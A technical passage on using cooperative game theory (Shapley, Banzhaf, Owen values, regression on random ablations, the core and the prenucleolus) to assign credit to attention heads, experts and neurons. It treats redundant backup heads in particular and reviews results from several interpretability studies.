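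Each measurement takes longer on a larger model, which usually also has more components. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 orders to score the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B. Each layer has eight experts, which are alternative MLPs, and two of them process each token. The calculation took just under nine days on one A100 GPU, or about three seconds per coalition. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, so at the same speed 1,000 orders would take about 36 days. The work is easy to divide between GPUs, so a well-funded group could afford a single study, but not one for every prompt and hypothesis.

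### Shortcuts and their effect on backups

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) recommends saving time by storing each payoff and reusing it when the same coalition comes up again. This helps most when there are few players. With 144 heads, there are only 144 coalitions of one head but more than 10<sup>42</sup> of 72 heads, so repeats are common only near the beginning and end of an order.

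A researcher can also limit the players to a few heads and measure every coalition. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* did this for ten heads of the IOI circuit. Measuring all 1,024 coalitions on five sets of prompts took 21 minutes on one CPU. The paper reports only the range of each head's marginal contributions, but the same payoffs would give exact Shapley values. At that speed, 26 heads would take about 190 days for one set of prompts. None of the ten heads was a backup name-mover, so the backups kept running in every coalition and could compensate for missing name-movers. Shapley values computed from these payoffs would understate the name-movers' importance, as happens in the two-head game when B is left running.

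Truncation saves time by skipping small coalitions. The researcher works through an order in reverse, removing heads from the intact model until too little of it is left. Ghorbani and Zou stopped when performance fell below a threshold, which reduced computation about tenfold. Held and Yang stopped when fewer than half the heads remained, which they said was meant to favour coalitions that contain most of the network.

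The second rule reduces the credit that redundant heads receive. Suppose either P or B is enough and the other 142 heads are irrelevant. Removing P does damage only if B has already been removed, which happens in half of all orders but in only about a quarter of those where P is among the first half of the heads removed. An indispensable head, which has no backup, does damage whenever it is removed. Truncation therefore lowers a redundant head's score from a half to about a quarter of an indispensable head's score, and the result is no longer a Shapley value.

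Adaptive sampling concentrates on the heads whose scores are still uncertain. Ghorbani and Zou wanted only the 100 most important units, so they stopped sampling a unit once it was clearly inside or outside that group. On an image classifier with 2,976 units, most scores needed fewer than 10,000 samples instead of about 100,000, and the ranking had a correlation of 0.988 with the slower method's ranking.

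### Studies of neurons, heads and experts

Most of these studies test their scores by removing the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring components together. Ghorbani and Zou scored 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. A filter is a unit that detects the same pattern at every position in an image. They removed a filter by replacing its output with its mean. Removing the 10 highest-scoring filters lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters had no effect. The highest-scoring filters clearly matter as a group. The test doesn't show how credit was divided within the group, since removing P and B together would also do great damage.

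To find harmful heads, Held and Yang trained XLM-R on English examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then scored its heads in 15 languages. Removing the heads with reliably negative scores, four to nine per language, raised accuracy by an average of 1.59 percentage points. One head had a positive score for Swahili but a strongly negative one for the other 14 languages, a difference that averaging over languages would have hidden. On a second task, labelling parts of speech, removing 18 heads raised accuracy in Chinese from 50.2% to 62.6%. However, removing 18 random heads raised it to 55.3%, so some of the gain did not depend on choosing heads by their scores.

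They also removed heads one after another in order of score. When 44% of the heads remained, accuracy was 12.2 points higher with the truncated scores than with gradients, and 15.1 points higher than with ordinary permutation sampling. Coalitions close to the intact model may be more relevant to pruning, although the ordinary estimates may also have been noisier. Gradients did better once more than 80% of the heads were gone, but by then neither ranking left a useful model.

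Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, applied the same method to grammar. They scored the 144 heads in each of BERT and RoBERTa on 67 English constructions, using accuracy at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair as the payoff. Constructions that linguists consider related, such as several restrictions on forming questions, tended to have similar scores across heads. Removing the ten highest-scoring heads, 7% of the total, greatly reduced accuracy on various constructions. They stopped sampling for each head once its score was reliably positive or negative. That is enough to identify harmful heads, but they also used the sizes of the scores to group constructions, and this stopping rule leaves those sizes less certain.

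Dixit and colleagues scored Mixtral's experts on arithmetic, language identification and capital cities. Removing one expert in the first layer reduced average accuracy by 16%, from 87.8%, while removing the other seven in that layer had little effect. They then used the arithmetic scores to choose which experts to remove and tested the model on school mathematics problems, of which the intact model solved about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts reduced accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-scoring expert. Removing the 40 highest-scoring experts reduced accuracy to zero.

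They suggest that redundancy may explain why the model tolerates losing 70 experts. The low scores alone would not justify removing them, because many duplicates of one essential expert would also have low scores, and losing every duplicate would be disastrous. Removing all 70 together gives better evidence that the model can do without them. In smaller networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, they found that training can change how widely the work is spread across neurons. Removing the top 40 of 200 neurons reduced accuracy to chance in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, but only to 50% in networks trained without one.

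A Shapley value can also divide up the work inside a single head. A head computes a query (what the current position looks for), a key (what each position offers for matching) and a value (what it passes on). Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, treat these as three players, Q, K and V. A player that is present comes from the clean prompt, and an absent one comes from the corrupted prompt. With eight coalitions, the score is exact:

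φ<sub>Q</sub> = ⅓[v(Q) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(QK) − v(K)] + ⅙[v(QV) − v(V)] + ⅓[v(QKV) − v(KV)].

On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, queries had the largest share in name-mover heads, and keys had the largest share in S-inhibition heads. The first result fits the circuit, since S-inhibition heads influence where the name-movers attend. The payoff in this game is how closely the head's own output points towards the right answer and away from the wrong one, so it is unaffected by how later heads respond to a change. This avoids self-repair, but the scores contain no information about backups in other heads.

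Some recent studies calculate Shapley values for heads without ablating them. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) trains a separate classifier on measurements of head activity to predict whether an answer is correct, then divides the classifier's prediction among the heads. A head can score highly because its activity accompanies correct answers, even if removing it would change nothing. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Shapley-based scores to choose heads, then sets those heads to zero and measures the change in the number of correct outputs. This ablation is needed to test whether such scores predict the effect of an intervention.

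### Criticisms and replies

The uniqueness theorem guarantees one answer for each game, but a model can define many games. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares 24 algorithms that explain predictions by scoring input features, and shows that the scores depend heavily on how an algorithm represents an absent feature. In one example, a model uses a person's height, weight and gender, and zero stands for an absent feature. Being male gets a score of 0 if the data record men as 0, and −10 if they record men as 1, even though the predictions are the same.

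One reply is to average over many replacement values instead of relying on a single arbitrary one. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* argues instead that the replacement is part of the question and that researchers should report it with the answer. The second reply is stronger for ablation, because zero and mean ablation remove different things. But it means that satisfying the axioms is no evidence that a researcher has chosen the right experiment.

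A related objection is that Shapley values can give credit to features the model never uses. Suppose feature 2 always equals feature 1, and the model reads only feature 1. If an algorithm fills in absent features with values that are likely given the present ones, feature 2 alone is enough to recover the prediction. This is the two-head game, so each feature gets half the credit. Chen and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to draw the replacement values without regard to the present features, making feature 2 a null player.

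Ordinary mean ablation already works this way, because it uses the same replacement whatever the other heads are doing. But it doesn't take credit away from a dormant backup. The backup gets credit because the model uses it when P is gone, whereas the copied feature gets credit only because the algorithm estimates the missing value from it. Retraining the model for each coalition would blur this difference again, because any component with the right information could learn to serve as a backup. The sampling procedure that Zheng and Raskutti give for statistical models has this problem, since it fits a new model at every step.

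Shapley values also give half their weight to coalitions that are missing more than half the heads, and a language model in that state may produce nonsense. Truncation reduces this weight but also reduces the credit for redundant heads. That may be a reasonable trade-off when the question is about pruning a few heads, but the small coalitions are the relevant ones when asking which heads could sustain the behaviour after heavy damage.

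The Shapley value's most serious limitation for backup circuits is that individual scores can't reveal redundancy. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that separate scores can't distinguish two neurons that depend on each other from two that do the same job. In the two-head game, where either head suffices, each head scores 1/2. Each also scores 1/2 in the dual game, where both heads are necessary. Every game has the same Shapley values as its dual, because removing heads in the reverse order passes through the same payoffs, so each head's loss on leaving equals its gain on joining. The Shapley value is therefore the same whether the payoff is surviving performance or damage, which settles an ambiguity that leave-one-out and add-one-in effects leave open. But removing a head that scores 1/2 may do no harm or may destroy performance completely. Dixit and colleagues propose also measuring interactions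 between pairs of neurons, which requires only further comparisons between coalition payoffs.

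## Duplicated heads, the Banzhaf value and grouped attribution

A network can spread one job over several heads, as GPT-2 small does with its three name-mover heads. It is unclear whether the heads' total credit should rise, fall or stay the same when more heads can do the job. Under the Shapley value, the total can rise or fall, depending on the rest of the circuit.

### Copies under the Shapley value

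The three-head game generalizes to one in which U works with n identical copies of P. The payoff is 1 if U and at least one copy are working, and 0 otherwise, so n = 2 gives the original game. When a researcher restores the heads in a random order, U completes the circuit unless it comes before every copy, which happens with probability 1/(n + 1). U's Shapley value is therefore n/(n + 1), and the copies share the remaining 1/(n + 1). With nine copies, U gets 0.9 and each copy gets about 0.011.

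Adding backups therefore shrinks the credit their role receives, even though removing all the copies still destroys the behaviour, just as removing U does.

The opposite happens if the other head can substitute for P instead of having to work alongside it. Suppose the payoff is 1 if at least one head is working, and the heads are n copies of P and one other head, R. The first head in the order supplies the whole payoff, so each head gets 1/(n + 1) and the copies together get n/(n + 1). Duplicating P therefore raises the total credit for its role and lowers R's credit.

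Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, give a formula that explains the difference. In a game with m players, adding one perfect copy of head i changes the combined Shapley value of the head and its copy by

Σ<sub>S</sub> [s!(m − s − 1)!/(m + 1)!] × (m − 2s − 1) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S ranges over the coalitions without i and s is the size of S. The factor m − 2s − 1 is positive for small coalitions and negative for large ones. Next to R, P adds 1 to the empty coalition, and the first copy raises the role's total by 1/6. Next to U, P adds 1 only to {U}, and the first copy lowers the total by 1/6. As the number of copies grows, one of them is almost certain to come early in the order, so their total approaches the original head's add-one-in effect. That effect is 1 next to R and 0 next to U.

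### The Banzhaf value

John Banzhaf proposed his index in 1965 as a measure of voting power. It is the plain average of a head's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the other heads:

β<sub>i</sub> = (1/2<sup>m−1</sup>) Σ<sub>S⊆N∖{i}</sub> [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

A researcher could estimate head i's Banzhaf value by ablating each of the other heads independently with probability 1/2, then measuring what head i adds. In the two-head game, P adds 1 to the empty coalition and nothing to {B}, so P and B each get 1/2, as they do under the Shapley value. In the three-head game, U adds 1 to three of the four coalitions of P and B, while P adds 1 to only one of the four coalitions of U and B. U therefore scores 3/4, and P and B score 1/4 each.

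These scores add up to 5/4, but the payoff is 1, so the Banzhaf value isn't efficient. The total can also be far below the payoff. If any one of ten heads is enough, each gets 1/512 and the total is about 0.02. Dividing the scores by their sum would restore efficiency, but the divisor differs from game to game, so the scores would no longer be additive and a researcher couldn't average them over prompts.

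The Banzhaf value satisfies the Shapley axioms of symmetry, null player and linearity, but it replaces efficiency with a merging axiom, which Lehrer (1988) introduced in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*. If heads i and j are merged into one player, so that the researcher always keeps both or ablates both, the axiom requires the merged player's score to equal the sum of the two separate scores. Han and colleagues list this axiom as 2-efficiency and note that the Banzhaf value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms.

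The proof takes one step. For any coalition S without i and j, the marginal contributions of the two heads are

[v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] + [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j})] + [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)] + [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i})].

The payoffs with only one of the two heads cancel, leaving 2[v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S)], twice what the merged player adds to S. The merged game has one fewer player, so its Banzhaf value averages over half as many coalitions, which accounts for the factor of 2.

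Merging heads can still change the scores of other heads. In the three-head game, P and B have a joint Banzhaf score of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Merging them keeps that score at 1/2 but lowers U's from 3/4 to 1/2, because U now lacks a partner in half of the possible coalitions instead of a quarter. Under the Shapley value, the same merger raises the pair's joint score from 1/3 to 1/2.

The axiom covers only two heads at a time. With three copies of P, each copy gets 1/8. Merging two of them gives the merged player 1/4, as the axiom requires, but also raises the third copy's score to 1/4. Merging all three gives 1/2, which is more than their separate total of 3/8.

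With n copies of P, each contributes only when U is working and all the other copies are absent. That happens in one of 2<sup>n</sup> coalitions, so the n copies together get n/2<sup>n</sup>. Their total is the same when the game also includes the rival R.

| Copies of P | Shapley total, with U | Shapley total, with R | Banzhaf total, either game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
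| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 10/11 | 0.01 |

### Robustness to copies

Economists and computer scientists have studied copying most directly in markets for training data. Several sellers supply data for one model and split the payment by each dataset's score. A seller can copy a dataset and register the copy under another name. Han and colleagues call a scoring rule replication robust if the original dataset's score is at least as high as the total score of all its copies, so a seller never earns more by copying.

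They prove that the Shapley value fails this test, while the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out pass it. They also simulated choosing facility sites to serve ten customers, and duplicated one of the ten sites up to 50 times. The total Shapley value of the site and its copies rose towards the value of that site alone. Their total Banzhaf value didn't change when the first copy was added, then fell towards zero as more were added.

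Their proofs assume diminishing returns, meaning that a player never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. The game with R satisfies this condition, but the game with U doesn't, because P adds nothing to the empty coalition and 1 to {U}. Copying lowers the Shapley total in that game, so the result about the Shapley value doesn't carry over to circuits in which heads depend on one another. The result about the Banzhaf value still holds there. In any game, a copy adds what the original would have added when all the other copies are absent, and nothing otherwise, so n copies together get n/2<sup>n−1</sup> times the original score. If the original score isn't negative, copying can't raise the total.

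Backup heads are rarely perfect copies, and the paper also covers near copies. Suppose k + 1 near copies each make the original's contribution when the others are absent and add at most ε when another one is present. Their total score is at most (k + 1)ε higher than the total for perfect copies. A backup that restores only part of the behaviour doesn't meet the first condition, so the bound doesn't cover it.

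This axiom suits a market better than a circuit, because nobody gains from a duplicated head and attribution has no fraud to deter. The axiom also sets only an upper limit, which leave-one-out satisfies by giving two perfect copies nothing. The Banzhaf value gives almost nothing to larger numbers of copies. Ten copies that work with U get a total of 0.01 for a job the model needs. Han and colleagues also propose a version of the Shapley value that puts less weight on small coalitions. This changes nothing in the three-head game, because no head adds anything to the empty coalition.

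A more suitable condition for circuits would be that copying a head leaves the total score of its role unchanged. The Banzhaf value satisfies this condition when one head becomes two, but not three or more.

### Semivalues and the ablation rate

The Banzhaf value, like the Shapley value and leave-one-out, is a semivalue, a rule that need not be efficient. The definition in *Value Theory Without Efficiency* requires symmetry and linearity. It also requires that no player score below zero in a game where adding players never lowers the payoff, and that players who never interact get exactly what they add. In an earlier report on the same work, Neyman, Dubey and Weber call efficiency a natural requirement when the aim is fair division. A researcher who wants to predict the effect of ablations has less reason to require it.

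The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, whereas the Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight. Since most coalitions are of medium size, they dominate the Banzhaf value. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, about 95% of the weight falls on coalitions in which between 60 and 83 of the other 143 heads are working. Coalitions in which nearly all heads are working have almost no influence, so anyone who distrusts measurements on heavily damaged models should distrust the Banzhaf value more than the Shapley value.

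A biased coin moves the weight elsewhere. Let q be the ablation rate, the probability of ablating each other head, and p = 1 − q the probability of keeping it. The weighted Banzhaf value is

β<sub>i</sub>(p) = Σ<sub>S⊆N∖{i}</sub> p<sup>s</sup>q<sup>m−1−s</sup> [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

In the two-head game, P contributes only when B is absent, so its score is q. In the three-head game, U's score is 1 − q² and P's score is pq.

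| Ablation rate | Two-head game (P, B) | Three-head game (U, P, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0% (leave-one-out) | (0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 5% | (0.05, 0.05) | (0.998, 0.048, 0.048) |
| 50% (Banzhaf) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25, 0.25) |
| 75% | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.44, 0.19, 0.19) |
| Near 100% (add-one-in) | (1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Average over all rates (Shapley) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.67, 0.17, 0.17) |

The ablation rate q also determines how duplicating a head changes the role's total score. With n identical heads, the total is nq<sup>n−1</sup> times the original score. Adding one duplicate therefore multiplies the total by 2q, which is 0.1 at an ablation rate of 5%, 1 at 50% and 1.5 at 75%.

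Measuring at two ablation rates can reveal more than a single Banzhaf or Shapley value. At ablation rate q, two heads each score q if either is enough, and 1 − q if both are necessary. These scores are equal at a rate of 50%, but at 5% they are 0.05 and 0.95. A score that rises with the ablation rate indicates redundancy, and one that falls indicates dependence. When a head has both relationships, as P does in the three-head game, the two effects can partly cancel.

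Diaz-Ortiz, Kempinski and colleagues (2023), in *Using Cooperative Game Theory to Prune Neural Networks*, chose the ablation rate to help them find a small set of neurons that could classify images or text without the rest. They removed neurons at random in two rounds, each time at the same rate, and looked for the rate at which the network's outputs varied most. They used that rate to estimate how many neurons a good small network needs, then scored each neuron in random coalitions of about that size. For someone who wants to remove only a few heads, the same reasoning would favour a low ablation rate.

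### Regression on random ablations

Researchers can estimate these scores for all heads at once with a linear regression. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, call the general task component modelling. The aim is to predict a model's output after the ablation of any set of components. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), uses the simplest such prediction:

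v(S) ≈ b + Σ<sub>i∈S</sub> w<sub>i</sub>.

One attribution method ablates a random set of components, records the output on one example, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. It then chooses the scores w<sub>i</sub> and the constant b that minimize the squared error between a linear prediction and the recorded outputs. Every run contributes to the score of every component, whereas ablating a single component measures only that component.

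*Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) shows that if the researcher keeps each player independently with probability p, the best-fitting scores in such a regression are the weighted Banzhaf values at p. At an ablation rate of 50%, they are the ordinary Banzhaf values. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proves the same result for regressions that predict a model's behaviour from the random subset of examples used to train it. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) builds on the 2022 result.

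COAR differs slightly because it ablates an exact fraction of the components each time. The number of working components is therefore fixed, so adding the same amount to every score and lowering b to match leaves all the predictions unchanged. The data determine only the differences between scores. The difference between the scores of heads i and j is the average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) over coalitions S of one fixed size. For weighted Banzhaf values, the difference is the same average, except that the size of S varies around a mean. With thousands of components that variation is relatively small, so the two methods should usually give similar differences.

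Shah and colleagues tested the scores on new random ablations. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual outputs when they ablated the same share of components as in the regression.

| Model and data | Components | Share ablated | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 images | 2,306 filters | 10% | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet images | 22,720 filters | 5% | 0.65 |
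| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 weight vectors | 2.5% | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions | 55,552 blocks of ten weight vectors | 2.5% | 0.66 |

On ResNet-50, the best alternative to COAR was adding up leave-one-out effects, which gave a correlation of only 0.34. Predictions generally got worse as the ablations grew larger than those used in the regression. For ResNet-18, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when the share of components ablated rose from 10% to 15%. When Shah and colleagues fitted ResNet-50 at both 5% and 10%, the 5% scores were better at predicting small ablations and the 10% scores were better at predicting large ones. Reports of COAR scores should therefore include the ablation rate used to fit them.

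A good average correlation is weak evidence about backups. Saunshi and colleagues show that the best linear fit leaves out exactly the interactions between components. In the two-head game, this fit explains 2q/(1 + q) of the variance, where q is the ablation rate. That is 67% at an ablation rate of 50% but only 10% at 5%. At 5%, though, P and B are both missing in just one run in 400. They rarely change the payoff, so a regression that misses their redundancy can still predict nearly all the other runs.

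Many regressions also include a penalty that pushes small scores to zero. Saunshi and colleagues analyse a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute scores, which sets a component's score to exactly zero if its unpenalized score is below λ/(2pq). This threshold is 2λ at an ablation rate of 50% and about 10.5λ at 5%. Low ablation rates therefore raise the threshold as well as shrinking the scores of redundant heads.

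Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, used a much higher ablation rate. They studied which heads carry information from picture to text when ten models name the main object in a picture. Ablating single heads revealed little. In 80% of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the answer's score, and Kim and colleagues suggest self-repair as a possible reason. They then ablated 75% of the heads at random, 10,000 times per picture, and fitted a regression. For every model, the regression explained on average more than 77% of the variance in unseen ablations, with correlations above 0.88. One picture took about 0.8 hours on one GPU.

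They tested the resulting ranking in two ways. First, they ablated all the heads and restored the highest-ranked ones until the answer's score reached 80% of its normal level. Second, they ablated the highest-ranked heads from the intact model until the score fell below 20%. Their ranking needed fewer heads in both tests than rankings based on single ablations or attention weights. Ablation rates above 50% worked better than lower ones, which fits the two-head game, where P's score rises with the rate.

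The second test needed many more heads than the first, and the gap grew with model size. Kim and colleagues see this as a sign of redundant heads. The two-head game has the same gap, since the first test needs one head and the second needs two.

The high rate lowers the scores of heads like U. At 75%, U scores only 0.44 in the three-head game, because its partners are often missing too. No single rate gives high scores to both redundant heads and the heads they depend on. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) estimates interactions as well as linear effects. This made it possible to remove more attention heads from Llama 3.1 8B than with a linear regression.

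### The Owen value

If a researcher already knows which heads share a role, the Owen value can keep the role's credit fixed. Guillermo Owen introduced it in 1977 for games in which some players belong to groups. It averages marginal contributions over random orders, as the Shapley value does, but uses only the orders in which the members of each group appear consecutively. For the three-head game with the groups {U} and {P, B}, that leaves four orders.

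| Order | U adds | P adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, P, B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| U, B, P | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| P, B, U | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, P, U | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The Shapley value also uses the orders P, U, B and B, U, P, in which U gets the credit because it joins between the two copies. The Owen value removes this advantage by keeping the copies together. With n copies of P in one group, the group comes after U in half the orders, so it gets 1/2 for any n and each copy gets 1/(2n). Against the rival R, the group also gets 1/2. The Owen value therefore satisfies the two-sided condition on copying, provided each new copy joins the original's group.

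The Owen value is efficient and additive, and gives null players nothing. It treats interchangeable heads equally only within a group. If ten copies form one group and R is on its own, R gets 1/2 and each copy gets 1/20, although swapping R with any copy wouldn't change the result of any ablation experiment. Two groups get the same total if they are interchangeable when the researcher keeps or ablates each group as a whole.

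Grouping also saves a lot of computation. Suppose a researcher puts the IOI circuit's name-movers and their backups in one group of 11 and keeps each of the other five roles as its own group. Scoring a head then requires splitting only that head's group, since every other group is included or left out as a whole. That leaves about 67,000 coalitions instead of 67 million. At the speed of the ten-head measurement described earlier, exact scores for one set of prompts would take about four and a half hours instead of 190 days.

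The main objection to grouped attribution is that it requires knowing the groups first. Grouping heads by what they attend to would have missed some of the backup name-movers, which Wang and colleagues found only through a joint ablation. Finding such heads without a known grouping requires other measurements.

A wrong grouping can also be worse than no grouping. Suppose a researcher groups U and P as one mechanism and leaves B by itself. The permitted orders are then U, P, B; P, U, B; B, U, P; and B, P, U. B never completes the circuit, so the Owen values of U, P and B are 3/4, 1/4 and 0. Grouping U with B instead would give P a score of 0. The grouping alone can therefore give a working backup the same score as an irrelevant head. With every head in its own group, the Owen value equals the Shapley value, and B scores 1/6.

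## The core and the nucleolus

The Shapley, Banzhaf and Owen values all average a head's marginal contributions. The core instead sets a condition on every coalition. A split of the payoff is in the core if the scores add up to the whole payoff and no set of heads gets less than it achieves unaided:

x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S,

where x<sub>i</sub> is head i's score and x(S) is the total score of the heads in S. The core may contain many splits, one, or none.

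In the two-head game, P and B each achieve 1 alone, so each must score at least 1. But the scores must add up to 1, so the core is empty.

In the three-head game, U and P together achieve 1, so B can get at most 0. U and B together also achieve 1, so P can get at most 0. Each head achieves 0 alone, so no score can be negative, and the only core split is (1, 0, 0). Acharya and de Raaij (2026), in *Feature Attribution*, describe the same game as a parliament in which three parties hold 3, 2 and 1 seats and a bill needs 4 votes. No bill can pass without the largest party, which needs the support of only one of the other two.

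The split (1, 0, 0) is also the leave-one-out result. In every game, a core split gives head i at most its leave-one-out effect, v(N) − v(N∖{i}), because the other heads must together get at least v(N∖{i}). It also gives head i at least its add-one-in effect, v({i}). A head with a perfect backup has a leave-one-out effect of zero, so it never gets positive credit in the core. Economists know the same effect from markets. If 1,000 people each own a left shoe, 1,001 each own a right shoe, and a pair sells for €10, the core gives €10 to every owner of a left shoe and nothing to the others.

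Gong and colleagues found that removing GPT-2 small's name-movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. If these 11 heads are the players, the upper limit means their core scores can add up to at most 1/1.9, or about 53%, of the payoff. Core scores must add up to the whole payoff, so the core is empty.

### Stability for parts that cannot leave

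The core condition comes from economics, where a group that gets less than it could earn alone has a reason to leave. Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You’ll Love the Core*, proposed the core for explaining machine learning models, partly because people who sell training data can withdraw it if the price is too low. Yan and Procaccia also cite behavioural studies in which the core predicted how people divide payments in a market. Neither argument applies to attention heads, which can't leave and receive no payment.

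Their other argument, that every group should get at least as much credit as it can earn alone, does carry over, as a condition on honest reporting. If three heads can sustain 80% of a behaviour by themselves, a report that assigns them 30% of the credit is misleading. But redundant heads make the condition impossible to meet. P and B can each sustain the whole behaviour alone, so each would need full credit, while efficiency limits the total to 100%.

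Without efficiency, the scores (1, 1) would give every coalition in the two-head game at least its value. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) relaxes efficiency and linearity, citing experiments in which efficiency was unnecessary or even harmful.

### When the core is empty

Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently found the exact condition for a non-empty core in the 1960s. Give each coalition S a weight λ<sub>S</sub> between 0 and 1, so that for every head the weights of the coalitions containing it add up to 1. The core is non-empty if and only if every such choice of weights satisfies

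Σ<sub>S</sub> λ<sub>S</sub> v(S) ≤ v(N).

Game theorists call a game with this property balanced. The two-head game is not balanced, because a weight of 1 on {P} and on {B} gives a sum of 2, which exceeds the payoff of 1. In some games, only fractional weights give a sum above the payoff. If a behaviour needs any two of three heads, dividing the heads into separate groups gives at most 1, but a weight of 1/2 on each of the three pairs gives 3/2.

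The three-head game is balanced because every coalition with a non-zero payoff contains U. The weights of the coalitions containing U add up to 1, so the weighted sum of payoffs can't exceed 1. The same reasoning applies to every game in which the full set achieves 1, all other payoffs are 0 or 1, and adding a head never lowers the payoff. In these games, the core is non-empty exactly when the behaviour has at least one indispensable head, and the indispensable heads then share all the credit.

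### Surviving performance or damage

The dual game, which assigns each coalition the damage from removing it, reverses both results. In the two-head game, only removing both heads does damage, so every non-negative split of 1 is in the core, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the three-head game, removing either U alone or P and B together does damage of 1. U must therefore get at least 1, and so must P and B together, but the total is only 1, so the core is empty.

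Atay and Trudeau (2024) state in *Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games* that, in general, the core of the dual is the anti-core of the original game, the set of splits in which no coalition gets more than it achieves alone. This is because if the heads in S get at least v(N) − v(N∖S), the damage from removing them, the other heads get at most v(N∖S), which is what they achieve alone.

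One core therefore sets a minimum for each coalition's credit, and the other sets a maximum. Two heads that can replace each other can't both get the minimum. Heads that achieve something only together can't all stay within the maximum, because at least one of them must get credit for the joint result. The three-head game contains both relationships, and an allocation meets its minimums only if P and B get no credit.

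### Excess and the prenucleolus

If the core is empty, a researcher can look for the split that comes closest to it. The excess of a coalition is the amount by which its payoff exceeds its score:

e(S, x) = v(S) − x(S).

In a core split, no coalition has positive excess. The least core consists of the splits that make the largest excess as small as possible, and there may be many of them. The prenucleolus is the one split that remains after also minimizing the second-largest excess, then the third, and so on, ignoring the empty coalition and the full set.

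The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, adds the requirement that each player get at least its solo payoff. *Simplifying the Kohlberg Criterion on the Nucleolus* (2016) notes that it exists only if some split meets that requirement. No split does in the two-head game, so the prenucleolus is more useful for redundant heads. The prenucleolus gives P and B 1/2 each, with an excess of 1/2 for either head alone.

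For surviving performance in the three-head game, the prenucleolus is (1, 0, 0), since it always lies in the core when there is one. The damage version takes two steps:

1. U alone has an excess of 1 − x<sub>U</sub>. P and B together have an excess of 1 − (x<sub>P</sub> + x<sub>B</sub>), which equals x<sub>U</sub> because the scores add up to 1. These two excesses always add up to 1, so the larger one is smallest when both are 1/2. U therefore gets 1/2, and P and B share the other 1/2.
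2. The next-largest excesses belong to {U, P} and {U, B}. They are 1/2 − x<sub>P</sub> and 1/2 − x<sub>B</sub>, which add up to 1/2, so the larger one is smallest when both are 1/4. P and B therefore get 1/4 each.

The result is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Adding the solo requirement would change it to (1, 0, 0), because removing U alone causes all the damage.

With n copies of P instead of two, the same steps give U 1/2 and each copy 1/(2n), so the copies' total stays at 1/2 however many there are. The Owen value gives the same scores only after the researcher puts the copies in one group, whereas the prenucleolus needs no grouping. The prenucleolus loses this advantage when another head, R, can also do the job alone. R is then interchangeable with every copy, so efficiency and symmetry require an equal split among all n + 1 heads.

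The prenucleolus equals the Shapley value in the two-head game but not in the three-head game. Delbianco and Tohmé (2026), in *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution*, prove that the two are equal whenever all Harsanyi dividends of three or more players are zero. The three-head game has a dividend of −1 for the full set, so the two can differ. The theorem also implies that if a researcher fits a model with only pairwise interactions to ablation data, the fitted model's prenucleolus is just its Shapley value, even if the two differ in the original game.

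### Which axioms the prenucleolus satisfies

The prenucleolus is efficient, treats interchangeable heads equally and gives null players zero, but it isn't additive. Suppose that on half the prompts the model needs U and at least one of P and B, and on the other half it needs either U or both P and B. The prenucleolus for U, P and B is (1, 0, 0) on the first half and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) on the second, which averages to (3/4, 1/8, 1/8). But the prenucleolus of the average payoff is (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

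Yan and Procaccia doubt that additivity matters, because a researcher can define the payoff over the whole test set from the start. This gives a single answer, but a circuit may use different backups on different prompts. A researcher who wants to trace the overall score back to those prompts needs the scores on individual prompts to average to it.

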